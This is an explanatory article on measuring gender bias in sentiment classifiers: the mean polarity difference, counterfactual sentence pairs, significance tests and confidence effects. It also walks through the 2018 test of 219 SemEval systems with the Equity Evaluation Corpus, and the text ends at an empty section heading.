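# Gender bias in sentiment classifiers: the mean polarity difference and how training data affects it

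## What is gender bias in a sentiment classifier?

A sentiment classifier is a program that scores or labels a text by how positive or negative it is. In most research, a classifier has a gender bias if its scores shift systematically when the people in a text change from men to women and nothing else changes. A common way to measure the shift is to score a male and a female version of every text, subtract the female version's score from the male version's, and average the differences. This average is the mean polarity difference.

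### What goes in and what comes out

A sentiment classifier's input is a piece of writing, such as a tweet, a product review or a newspaper editorial. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes sentiment as the writer's attitude, good or bad, to an object such as a restaurant or a political candidate. The simplest classifiers label the writing positive or negative. Others add a neutral label, or use five steps that match the stars of a customer review. Many return a number called the polarity score, which in this field usually runs from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

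Some tools use other scales. The word-list tools in *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), a study of posts in online health communities, score from −1 to 1, with scores between −0.1 and 0.1 counting as neutral. A difference of 0.1 is a tenth of the range on a scale from 0 to 1 but a twentieth on a scale from −1 to 1, so readers often need to convert figures from different papers before comparing them.

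Marketing departments, political analysts and social scientists use sentiment classifiers to follow opinion. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) describe a common study design, in which researchers compute the share of posts that express some emotion and compare it with a baseline, for instance before and after an election. Other programs may use a classifier's score to rank films for a recommendation page or sort the queue at a helpline.

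### How people build them

The oldest method of sentiment classification needs no training. It uses a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with a positive or negative value for each, and combines the values of the words it finds in a text. One popular lexicon has 6,885 entries. Anyone can inspect what each word contributed to the score, as *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) points out, but the method handles context badly. According to *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026), lexicons remain common in industry even though newer methods lead the academic benchmarks.

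A word-count model learns from texts that people have labelled. It counts each word and ignores word order. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example using naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods of this kind. The training set has five film reviews, three negative (one reads "entirely predictable and lacks energy") and two positive ("very powerful" and "the most fun film of the summer"). The text to classify is "predictable with no fun".

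The model starts from the share of each class, 3/5 negative and 2/5 positive. It then multiplies in, for each word, how frequent that word was in the training reviews of the class. It adds one to every count, so that a word missing from one class does not reduce the whole product to zero, and it skips "with", which never occurred in training. That gives

- negative: 3/5 × 2/34 × 2/34 × 1/34 ≈ 0.000061
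- positive: 2/5 × 1/29 × 1/29 × 2/29 ≈ 0.000033

and the model returns "negative". Dividing the positive product by the sum of the two turns this into a polarity score of about 0.35.

This example shows how gender bias could arise. Suppose one of the negative reviews had also contained the word "dad", and no review had contained "mom". The model would then raise the odds of "negative" by a factor of about 1.7 whenever a text contained "dad", while "mom" would have no effect. This difference would be an accident of which words appeared in the five reviews. In a word-count model trained only on labelled texts, any such association has to come from those texts.

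Pre-trained models such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, are trained in two stages. In pre-training, BERT learned to fill in missing words in a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, without labels for any particular task. This taught it a lot about which words tend to occur together. In the second stage, fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, here sentiment. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, add a new output layer with random starting values and train it together with the model on customer reviews. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, trained on half of a public set of 50,000 film reviews from the website IMDb. In that set, reviews with four stars or fewer count as negative, those with seven or more count as positive, and those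 in between are left out.

A link between gendered words and good or bad sentiment can therefore enter at either stage. Pre-training text is not neutral about gender. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, counted words in Wikipedia biographies and found "presiding" and "oversee" among the verbs most typical of men's biographies, and "cooking" and "kissing" among those most typical of women's. Whether patterns like these change a sentiment score has to be tested separately. The stage matters because many developers start from the same few public models, so a flaw in one of them could appear in otherwise unrelated classifiers.

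Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can classify sentiment without being fine-tuned for it. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) notes that they work from an instruction alone or from a few examples. Smirnov and colleagues used a simple instruction that names the task, lists three permitted labels (negative, neutral, positive) and asks for the answer in a fixed format. A user who wants a polarity score can ask for a number instead.

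### The person in the text and the person who wrote it

People use "gender bias" to mean two largely unrelated things. A classifier's score may change with the gender of the person the text is about, or the classifier may make more errors on texts by men than on texts by women, or the reverse. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, criticizes the same confusion over "racial bias", which some papers use to mean bias in the text and others to mean bias in the treatment of its author. For gender, Dinan and colleagues distinguish between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking.

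The sentence "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking" mentions a man, but its author could be a man or a woman. To study the effect of the person mentioned, a researcher changes "dad" to "mom" and scores the sentence again, without needing to know the correct score. Studying the effect of the author is harder because it requires texts by people whose gender is on record and a correct answer for every text. Smirnov and colleagues got both from a social network whose users state their gender and tag each post with their own mood. The classifiers in that study received no information about who wrote each text, but error rates can still differ between texts by men and texts by women, for instance if men and women describe their feelings differently.

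The mean polarity difference concerns only the gender of the person mentioned in a text, not the writer's. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) states that it does not examine accuracy on texts written by different groups. Yet one of the harms it gives as motivation is a support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's, where the relevant gender is the caller's. A classifier could have a mean polarity difference of zero and still misread complaints from women more often than complaints from men.

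Even when gender means the gender of the person mentioned, a classifier can show bias in its error rates but not in its paired scores, or the reverse. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) make the general argument in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Suppose, for example, that women appear only in reviews of romances and men only in reviews of war films. A classifier could label all of these reviews correctly and still change its score when the genders are swapped, since the data contain no swapped reviews for it to get wrong. It could also give both versions of every review the same score while getting the romances right and the war films wrong. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) call equal performance across sets of texts group fairness, and equal treatment of different versions of the same text counterfactual fairness.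 The mean polarity difference is a measure of counterfactual fairness.

### The counterfactual pair and its assumption

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a text that differ only in the gender of the people mentioned. The "dad" and "mom" sentences from Kiritchenko and Mohammad are such a pair. They produced their sentences from templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for a person and, in most cases, a slot for an emotion word. Jentzsch and Turan instead rewrote real film reviews. They used a term list of paired words, such as "he" and "she", and put every listed word into its male form for one version and its female form for the other. A review that mentioned both men and women therefore has only one gender in each version.

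Behind the method stands an assumption: the two versions ought to get the same score. Garg and colleagues write it as

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where x is a text, x′ its counterfactual version, f the classifier's output and ε (epsilon) the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. The attraction is that cause and effect are unusually clear. Only one thing about the text has changed, so any change in the score must come from it, and there is no need for human judges to agree on how sad the sentence is.

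The assumption is hard to dispute for the heartbreaking conversation, since the writer reports the same distress in both versions, but it does not hold for every text. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs in which the swap changes the right answer. In their example, from the detection of abusive comments, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should tell them apart. A milder case in sentiment is "She was the first woman to win the prize", which reports a breakthrough, whereas "He was the first man to win the prize" probably means that the prize is new, or that only women had won it before. Such differences are more likely in a long review than in a short template sentence. Averaging over thousands of pairs helps only if the differences favour men about as often as women.

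### Two kinds of harm

Showing that a difference in scores harms anyone requires further argument. Researchers usually divide the possible harms into two kinds, which Blodgett and colleagues define as follows. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or ignores its existence. Allocational harm (some papers write "allocative") arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly.

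A sentiment classifier could contribute to both representational and allocational harm. If it regularly gives lower scores to sentences about women, it ties women to negative feeling, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count as representational harm. Allocational harm can arise when another system uses the scores. Jentzsch and Turan worry that a classifier could underrate a film's reviews because of the gender of the performers or characters, a recommendation system could then show the film to fewer people, and somebody could lose money. The loss occurs only if each of these steps happens. Its size also depends on how the recommendation system uses the scores, so it can't be determined from the score difference alone.

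Researchers have not always distinguished allocational from representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) object that work on representational harm uses the word "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for what then happens to people. They write about systems that generate text, but their objection also applies to sentiment classifiers. A lower polarity score for "mom" is system behaviour, and any harm would come from its effects.

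Unequal error rates between authors fit neither kind very well. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme with a separate category, quality-of-service harm, for a system that works less well for some people than for others. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) follows an older scheme that classifies this as representational harm. The label matters little, as long as nobody takes a gap in paired scores as evidence that the system works less well for some people.

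### Male and female only

Nearly all of these tests treat gender as binary. Jentzsch and Turan call this a major limitation of their own study, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use binary tests in all five of their languages. Tests are binary partly because English has pairs such as "father" and "mother" but few established counterparts for people who are neither men nor women. Swapping "he" for "they" can also change the number of people in the sentence, so the two versions differ in more than gender. Dinan and colleagues criticise gendered word lists for this reason, and also because many words that are not gendered by definition, such as "pregnant", are still used mostly with one gender.

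The mean polarity difference is also hard to extend beyond two genders. Czarnowska and colleagues explain that a measure for two groups extends easily to more only if the order of the groups makes no difference, and in subtraction it does. Their experiments include terms such as "agender" and "bigender", which shows that wider tests are possible with other measures. A male-minus-female average leaves out such terms, so a value of zero doesn't show how a classifier scores texts about non-binary people.

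## How is the mean polarity difference calculated?

Calculating the mean polarity difference takes only one subtraction for each counterfactual pair and an average over all the pairs. But large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, and the size of the average depends partly on how confident the classifier is.

### Making the pairs

Jentzsch and Turan used the 25,000 IMDb reviews that they had not trained on. They removed the punctuation, lowercased the text and swapped gendered words using one of three lists of word pairs. The shortest list has five pairs of pronouns, the next has 17 pairs modelled on older lists of family words, and the longest has 341 pairs, covering as many clearly gendered words as they could collect.

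Gendered words do not always have an obvious counterpart. "Lady" could become "gentleman" or "lord", and in such cases the researchers used the likelier word or chose at random. They changed "lesbian" to "gay" in the male version but left "gay" unchanged in the female version, since a woman can be gay too. For words with more than one meaning, such as "miss", which can be a title or a verb, they used the more frequent meaning or dropped the word from the list. The pronoun "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her car", so a program that replaces words one at a time will sometimes get it wrong. Kiritchenko and Mohammad avoided this problem by writing their own template sentences and choosing the right form for each.

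Some tests change names instead, but names have associations of their own. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) report that their sentiment model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at −0.30, "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1. The male-minus-female difference is −0.20 with Perry and +0.30 with Rihanna, so neither figure is good evidence about gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used ordinary first names and averaged the scores for 20 male names and for 20 female names before subtracting, which should reduce much of the effect of individual names.

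### The two averages

Write mᵢ for the polarity score of the male version of text i, and fᵢ for the score of the female version. With N pairs, Jentzsch and Turan's definitions come to

- difference for one pair: dᵢ = mᵢ − fᵢ
- mean polarity difference: (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N
- mean absolute difference: (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_N|) / N

They call the two averages "total bias" and "absolute bias". If scores run from 0 to 1, the mean polarity difference can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the male versions scored higher on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtract in the opposite direction, so their signs have to be reversed before the two papers are compared.

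Here are five invented pairs.

| Pair | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.02, so the mean polarity difference is 0.02 / 5 = 0.004. Their absolute values add up to 0.10, so the mean absolute difference is 0.10 / 5 = 0.02, five times as large.

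The gap between 0.004 and 0.02 comes from cancelling. Pairs 1 and 3 favour the male version and contribute (0.04 + 0.02) / 5 = 0.012. Pairs 2 and 5 favour the female version and contribute (0.03 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.008. The mean polarity difference is the pro-male part minus the pro-female part, and the mean absolute difference is their sum. Anyone who has both published averages can therefore recover the two parts:

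- pro-male part = (mean absolute difference + mean polarity difference) / 2 = (0.02 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.012
- pro-female part = (mean absolute difference − mean polarity difference) / 2 = (0.02 − 0.004) / 2 = 0.008

The mean absolute difference is worth checking whenever the mean is close to zero. One of Jentzsch and Turan's classifiers, built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, had a mean polarity difference of 0.0002 with the 17-pair list, which suggests no bias. But its mean absolute difference was 0.0093, so its pro-male and pro-female parts were each just under 0.005. The swap changed its scores, but not in a consistent direction. Random variation in the scores also raises the mean absolute difference, because absolute values can't cancel each other out.

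Papers also differ in whether they include zero differences in the average. A review that contains no listed word has two identical versions and a difference of zero, like pair 4. Without that pair, the example's averages rise to 0.005 and 0.025. Jentzsch and Turan give both kinds of average, but their main results leave the zeros out. With the pronoun list, about 8,700 of the 25,000 reviews showed no difference for most of their classifiers, so leaving out the zeros makes those classifiers' averages about one and a half times as large.

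### Significance tests

Even if a classifier had no consistent preference, the average over a particular set of texts would rarely be exactly zero. Researchers use a significance test to check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error:

t = mean difference / (s / √N)

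where s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how widely they scatter. In the example s is about 0.027, so the standard error is 0.027 / √5 ≈ 0.012 and t is about 0.3. By the usual convention t has to exceed roughly 2 in a large sample, and more in a small one, so five pairs like these are no evidence of bias.

If 25,000 pairs had the same mean and scatter, the standard error would shrink to about 0.00017 and t would be over 23. The difference would still be only 0.004 of the scale, but chance would not plausibly explain it. With that many pairs, even a mean of 0.0004 would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had 1,584 pairs of scores per system. Because they ran 438 tests (219 systems, each tested for gender and for race), they divided the threshold by 438 to limit false positives. With a scatter of 0.027, a mean of about 0.003 would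 have passed even this much stricter threshold.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Jentzsch and Turan chose, does not require the differences to follow a bell curve. It drops differences of zero, ranks the rest by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks for each direction. In the example, the ranks are 4 for +0.04, 3 for −0.03, 2 for +0.02 and 1 for −0.01. The male side gets 4 + 2 = 6 and the female side 3 + 1 = 4. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, 14 of the 16 possible combinations of signs would give totals at least this uneven, so this test also gives no evidence of a gender difference.

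Because the Wilcoxon test uses ranks, it can give a significant result when the mean is practically zero. This happened with the ALBERT classifier above, which had a mean of 0.0002 and a highly significant test result. About 10,600 reviews scored higher in the male version and 7,700 in the female version, but the differences that favoured women were larger, so they almost cancelled the others in the mean. These counts come from the paper's appendix and assume that two of its column headings are swapped, as they appear to be.

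Neither test measures how big a bias is. Jentzsch and Turan warn that their large sample probably contributed to their high significance levels. Czarnowska and colleagues illustrate the general point with a three-label sentiment classifier that they tested on male and female names. The bias measures were low, but the Wilcoxon test gave a probability of about three in a million that chance alone would produce such a difference.

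One remedy is to report an effect size next to the test. A common one, Cohen's d, divides the mean difference by the standard deviation and does not grow with the number of pairs. In the example it is about 0.15. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) used it to study language models that judge whether political statements are true. Two of the six models were harsher on speakers with female job titles. The difference was statistically significant, but Cohen's d was below 0.10, which the paper calls negligible. Another remedy is an equivalence test, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. With a tolerance of 0.01, the 25,000 invented pairs would show a difference that is real but too small to matter.

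Both tests also assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs built from templates are not. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 1,584 pairs come from 144 combinations of a template and an emotion word, with eleven pairs in each. If a classifier scores "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking" oddly, it may well do the same when "uncle" or "brother" replaces "dad". If the differences within a combination had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean would be 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 times as large as the tests assume, and the 1,584 pairs would give about as much information as 264 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument*, which uses several paraphrases of each question, resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Resampling whole templates would work in the same way,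 although with only eleven templates the margin of error would be rough.

### Cut-offs and confidence

Many applications use only the label. A classifier gets from score to label with a cut-off, often 0.5, and a gender swap changes the label only if the cut-off lies between the two scores. If the swap shifts every score by the same small amount δ (delta), then

share of labels that flip ≈ δ × g(c)

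where c is the cut-off and g(c) is the density of scores there: the share of texts in a narrow band around the cut-off, divided by the width of the band. Take a shift of 0.01. If the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1 and about 1% of labels flip. If nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1 and the density in the middle is only 0.1, about one label in a thousand flips. If the scores crowd around 0.5 with a density of 3, the figure is 3%.

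Two classifiers with the same mean polarity difference can differ thirtyfold in how many labels change. In practice, the shift in score also varies from text to text, and only texts near the cut-off can change label. A classifier that favours men only in glowing reviews could have a clearly positive mean difference without changing any labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how much labels depend on the cut-off by putting the names of controversial public figures into online comments and running a toxic language classifier on them. Roughly 10% to 40% of the comments that counted as toxic could change label, depending on where they set the cut-off.

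Confidence complicates things further. Many classifiers first compute a number z that can take any value, the log-odds, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A log-odds of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and each further step moves the score less as it approaches 0 or 1. For a small push in log-odds,

change in score ≈ p(1 − p) × push

Suppose that replacing "she" with "he" always adds 0.1 to the log-odds. At p = 0.5 the score rises by about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. At p = 0.9 it rises by 0.009, and at p = 0.99 by only 0.001. Two classifiers could therefore have the same gender effect on the log-odds, but if one gives scores near 0.5 and the other near 0.99, their mean polarity differences would differ by a factor of 25. A classifier will also tend to show smaller differences on strongly worded reviews than on lukewarm ones. When one model has a smaller difference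 than another, it may be less biased, or its scores may just be closer to 0 or 1.

Averaging differences in log-odds instead of scores would not remove the effect of confidence, because log-odds depend on it too. For example, a pair with log-odds of 2.1 and 2.0 has scores of about 0.891 and 0.881. If every log-odds value is doubled, no label changes at a cut-off of 0.5 and every text keeps its rank, but the difference in log-odds rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the difference in scores falls from 0.010 to 0.003. Garg and colleagues penalize the difference in log-odds when they train a classifier to treat both versions alike, but they report the difference in scores.

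Whether this is a fault depends on how the scores are used. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, argue that a good measure of bias should change when the scores are stretched. They write about lenders, whose decisions may rely on the score itself and who often choose a cut-off only after the model is finished. The argument also holds for a film site that averages polarity scores, since a difference of 0.003 affects the average less than one of 0.010. It is much weaker when a researcher wants to know which of two models has learned more about gender. For that comparison, the mean polarity difference is safest when the two models' scores have a similar spread, but papers seldom report the spread.

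### Other ways to measure the difference

A researcher could also compare the average score of texts about men with that of texts about women, without rewriting any of them. This avoids clumsy swaps, and if the texts come with correct labels, the researcher can compare error rates as well. Of the 22 published measures that Czarnowska and colleagues sorted, 16 compare separate sets of texts and six compare versions of the same text. Thirteen of the 16 use predicted labels, while all six paired measures use probabilities, which also reflect changes too small to alter a label.

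The texts in the unpaired comparison differ in much more than gender. If the women in a collection appear mostly in badly reviewed films, the classifier will correctly give texts about women lower scores. The unpaired comparison is also less precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap is about 0.013 with 1,000 texts about men and 1,000 about women. With 1,000 pairs whose differences vary as much as those in the example, it is about 0.0009, because subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of whatever the two versions share. The unpaired comparison would need roughly 250 times as many texts to match that.

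Some classifiers return one of five labels instead of a continuous score. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, number the labels from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) and subtract the female label from the male one, so the difference for a pair ranges from −4 to 4. Dividing by 4 converts the result to the scale used here. They also print a table of the paired labels, with one version's label in the rows and the other's in the columns. If the swap changes nothing, every pair lies on the diagonal. The table can distinguish between cases that have the same mean. For example, the mean is 0.12 if three pairs in a hundred drop from 5 to 1, and also if twelve pairs in a hundred drop by a single step. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that acts only on very negative reviews. In their own tests, models without pre-training tended to make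 the extreme jumps, while pre-trained models tended to make the small steps.

Distribution-based measures compare all the male scores with all the female scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) needed such a measure in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* because each version of a prompt produced many scores. They gave a language model the beginning of a sentence, had it write many continuations, and scored these with a sentiment classifier. They then compared the distributions of scores using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance also equals the gap between the two shares of positive texts, averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1, so it does not depend on a single arbitrary cut-off.

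For the five pairs in the table, the male scores sorted by size are 0.15, 0.48, 0.52, 0.63 and 0.90, and the female scores are 0.15, 0.48, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.88. The differences between scores at the same position in the two lists are 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so the distance is their average, 0.008. The distance is never less than the absolute value of the mean polarity difference (here 0.004) or more than the mean absolute difference (here 0.02). It is smaller than the mean absolute difference here because sorting ignores the original pairing, and the scores in pairs 1 and 2 moved in opposite directions and nearly swapped.

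Huang and colleagues largely avoid this loss by computing a distance for each prompt and then averaging. With a classifier that returns a single score per text, their method would give the mean absolute difference. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, includes the measure in a software library as "counterfactual sentiment parity", but the formula there compares all the responses to one group's prompts with all the responses to the other's, so opposite effects can cancel again. The distance also has no sign. Miroshnikov and colleagues restore the direction by splitting the distance into a part that favours one group and a part that favours the other, much like the pro-male and pro-female parts above.

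Finally, the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different labels. In the table, with a cut-off of 0.5, pair 1 is positive only in its male version and pair 2 only in its female version, so the flip rate is 40%. But three of the five texts are positive in each version, so the share of positive labels doesn't change. For this reason, Chalehchaleh and colleagues count flips in each direction separately. Adding the two counts gives the total instability, which is analogous to the mean absolute difference, and subtracting them gives the net advantage, which is analogous to the mean polarity difference.

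Changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel in an average. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models how urgently emergency patients needed care, using pairs of cases that differed in the patient's gender and first name. One model, Nemotron-3-Super, gave different answers in 43.8% of pairs. For every 100 pairs in which it rated the man as less urgent, there were 92 in which it rated the woman as less urgent, so a measure like the mean polarity difference would be close to zero even though the answers often differed within pairs.

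Language models may also change their answers when a question is repeated, and a flip rate includes that noise. Young and Matthews checked this with Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs after the swap but in only about 0.4% of identical repeats, so randomness explains very little of the flipping in that model. The mean polarity difference needs this check less because random changes go in both directions and average out over many pairs.

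## What did the test of 219 systems with template sentences find?

In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada used one set of template sentences to test 219 systems that score sentiment or emotion. About three quarters of the systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender. The differences were mostly small, and the systems that scored sentiment usually gave the higher scores to sentences about women.

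### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated 8,640 English sentences from eleven templates they wrote, and named the collection the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Seven of the templates include an emotion word, as in "My daughter feels devastated". The other four report something neutral, such as seeing a person in the market.

Sixty expressions fit the person slot. Twenty are noun phrases in ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "this girl" and "this boy", and "my aunt" and "my uncle". The other 40 are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (African American or European American), such as Latoya, Darnell, Heather and Ryan. The emotion words come from Roget's Thesaurus and express anger, fear, joy or sadness at different strengths. Each of the seven templates takes 20 of these words, which gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences per template and 8,400 across the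 seven. The four neutral templates add 4 × 60 = 240 sentences.

Seven templates with 20 emotion words each give 140 combinations, and four neutral templates bring the total to 144. Each of these has eleven pairs of scores, which makes 1,584 pairs per system. Ten of the eleven come from the noun phrases and only one from the averaged names, so the gender results mostly reflect words like "mom" and "uncle".

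### The competition

The systems were entries in a competition to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much anger, fear, joy or sadness the writer of a tweet felt, or how positive the writer's state of mind was (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018, *SemEval-2018 Task 1*). Only the last of these five tasks, which the organisers called valence, has a polarity score as its output. It drew 36 of the 219 entries. The entries came from 50 teams, many of which used similar models for several tasks, so there were far fewer than 219 independent designs.

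To label the tweets, the organisers showed people four tweets at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the least (or the most and least angry, and so on). A tweet's score depends on how often people chose it as the most and how often as the least. The training set for valence had only 1,181 tweets, but teams could add any other data. The teams then ran their finished systems on two test sets, one of ordinary tweets and one of unknown origin. They learned only after the competition that the second set was a test for bias, so they could not have tuned their systems to pass it.

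The template sentences don't fit the task perfectly. The systems had to judge the writer's state of mind, but in "My daughter feels devastated" the devastated person is someone else, so the right score is unclear. The comparison is still valid because the score should be the same for "my son".

### Differences by task

Of the 219 entries, 167 showed a significant gender difference, even with the probability threshold lowered to about one in 9,000 to correct for 438 tests.

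| Task | Entries | Women scored higher | Men scored higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |

A higher valence score means more positive sentiment, so 22 of the 36 sentiment systems had a negative mean polarity difference. The direction reversed for fear, where about twice as many systems gave higher scores to sentences about men as gave higher scores to sentences about women. Kiritchenko and Mohammad think these results match common stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The match is loose, since the sadness systems split almost evenly.

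For each group of systems, Kiritchenko and Mohammad report two averages instead of a single mean polarity difference. One covers the pairs in which the female version scored higher, and the other covers the pairs in which the male version did. In the systems with a significant difference, neither average exceeded 0.03 in size. For the 22 valence systems that favoured women, the averages were −0.023 and +0.013 (male minus female). If the female version scored higher in two thirds of the pairs, the mean polarity difference would be about −0.011, but the paper does not give the actual shares.

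Single pairs differed far more, by as much as 0.34, apparently leaving aside one entry whose scores look like random guesses. Within a single system, the gap between the most pro-male and the most pro-female pair reached 0.57. These differences come from changing one word. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that a longer text can contain several gendered words, which may have a bigger effect together.

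### Why some systems showed no significant difference

Most of the 52 entries without a significant difference performed poorly on the ordinary tweets. Among the five most accurate entries for each task, only three on anger, one on joy and one on sadness had no significant difference, and none did on fear or valence.

Many of the inaccurate systems reacted strongly to the swap, but in no consistent direction. On anger, the twelve entries without a significant difference had average differences of −0.042 in the pairs that leaned towards women and +0.043 in those that leaned towards men, so the two nearly cancelled. In the entries with a significant difference, these averages were between 0.010 and 0.019 in size. Greater scatter also raises the mean difference needed for significance in the t-test. With differences of about 0.042 in both directions, the mean has to reach roughly 0.004, whereas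 with differences of about 0.015, a mean below 0.002 is enough.

The least accurate emotion system may exaggerate this contrast. Its differences ranged from −1 to 1, as random guessing would produce. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so if this system is among the twelve on anger, it could account for more than half of the 0.042. On valence, the five systems without a significant difference had averages of −0.020 and +0.018, similar to the other systems.

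Accuracy and sensitivity to gender were not consistently related either. The top ten or fifteen systems on a task tended to have a narrower range of differences, but so did some of the worst. A poor system whose scores hardly change with any word will presumably score sentences with "mom" and "dad" about the same.

When Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the analysis on the neutral sentences alone, the number of entries with a significant difference fell from 167 to 29. Five of the 29 were on valence, and all five scored women higher. Much of the drop comes from the smaller sample. The neutral templates provide only 44 pairs, a thirty-sixth of the full set, so if the differences vary as much between pairs, the average difference has to be six times as large to be significant.

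The average differences tended to be larger on the neutral sentences, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that gendered words can matter more when a sentence has no emotion word. This is plausible because the system then has few other cues, but the evidence is thin. Across all valence entries, the averages went from −0.020 and +0.014 to −0.025 and +0.017, while on anger, fear and joy they changed by no more than 0.001. All 44 neutral pairs also come from only four template sentences.

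### The race results

For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for the 20 African American names with the average for the 20 European American names in each of the 144 combinations. The results were more one-sided than for gender. On valence, 29 of 36 systems gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, four did the opposite and three showed no significant difference. On anger, fear and sadness, between 28 and 35 of the 46 systems gave higher scores to sentences with African American names.

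The race differences were smaller, with a range of at most 0.15 within any one system, compared with 0.57 for gender. But the method makes this gap look larger, because the race scores were averaged over 20 names on each side, which smooths out unusual scores for individual words.

### Where the bias came from

The organisers also entered a simple baseline, a word-count model trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It too had a small gender bias, with a range of differences between 0.09 and 0.2 depending on the task. It gave men higher scores on anger, fear and sadness, and women higher scores on valence. Some gendered words must therefore have appeared more often in labelled tweets with certain emotions.

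The organisers had collected the tweets in a fairly standard way, by searching Twitter for emotion words and having people score the results, so other data sets made this way could have the same problem. But with so few training tweets, the weight of a word like "aunt" may depend on a handful of them, and another sample might have shifted it in the opposite direction.

The labelled tweets are unlikely to explain all of the bias. On valence and fear, the baseline's gender differences went in the same direction as those of most entries, but on anger it scored men higher while more entries scored women higher. The mismatch is greater for race, where the baseline's differences went against the majority of entries on every task except joy. Those differences had a range of less than 0.002, probably because few of the 40 names occur in such a small training set. The 29 valence systems that gave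 higher scores to sentences with European American names most likely did so because of something the teams had added.

The most accurate valence entry, by a team called SeerNet, used a neural network trained to predict emoji, two other models that turn sentences into numbers, and several emotion lexicons. It fed all of these into further models that made the prediction. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the median team and 0.59 for the baseline. Any of its components could have carried a gender bias, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that a learning method can also amplify, reverse or hide a bias in its training data.

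To find the cause in a given system, someone would have to retrain it several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad analysed only the predictions and left causes to later work. The competition took place before Google released BERT, so none of the entries was the kind of fine-tuned model that soon became standard.

### Later uses of the corpus

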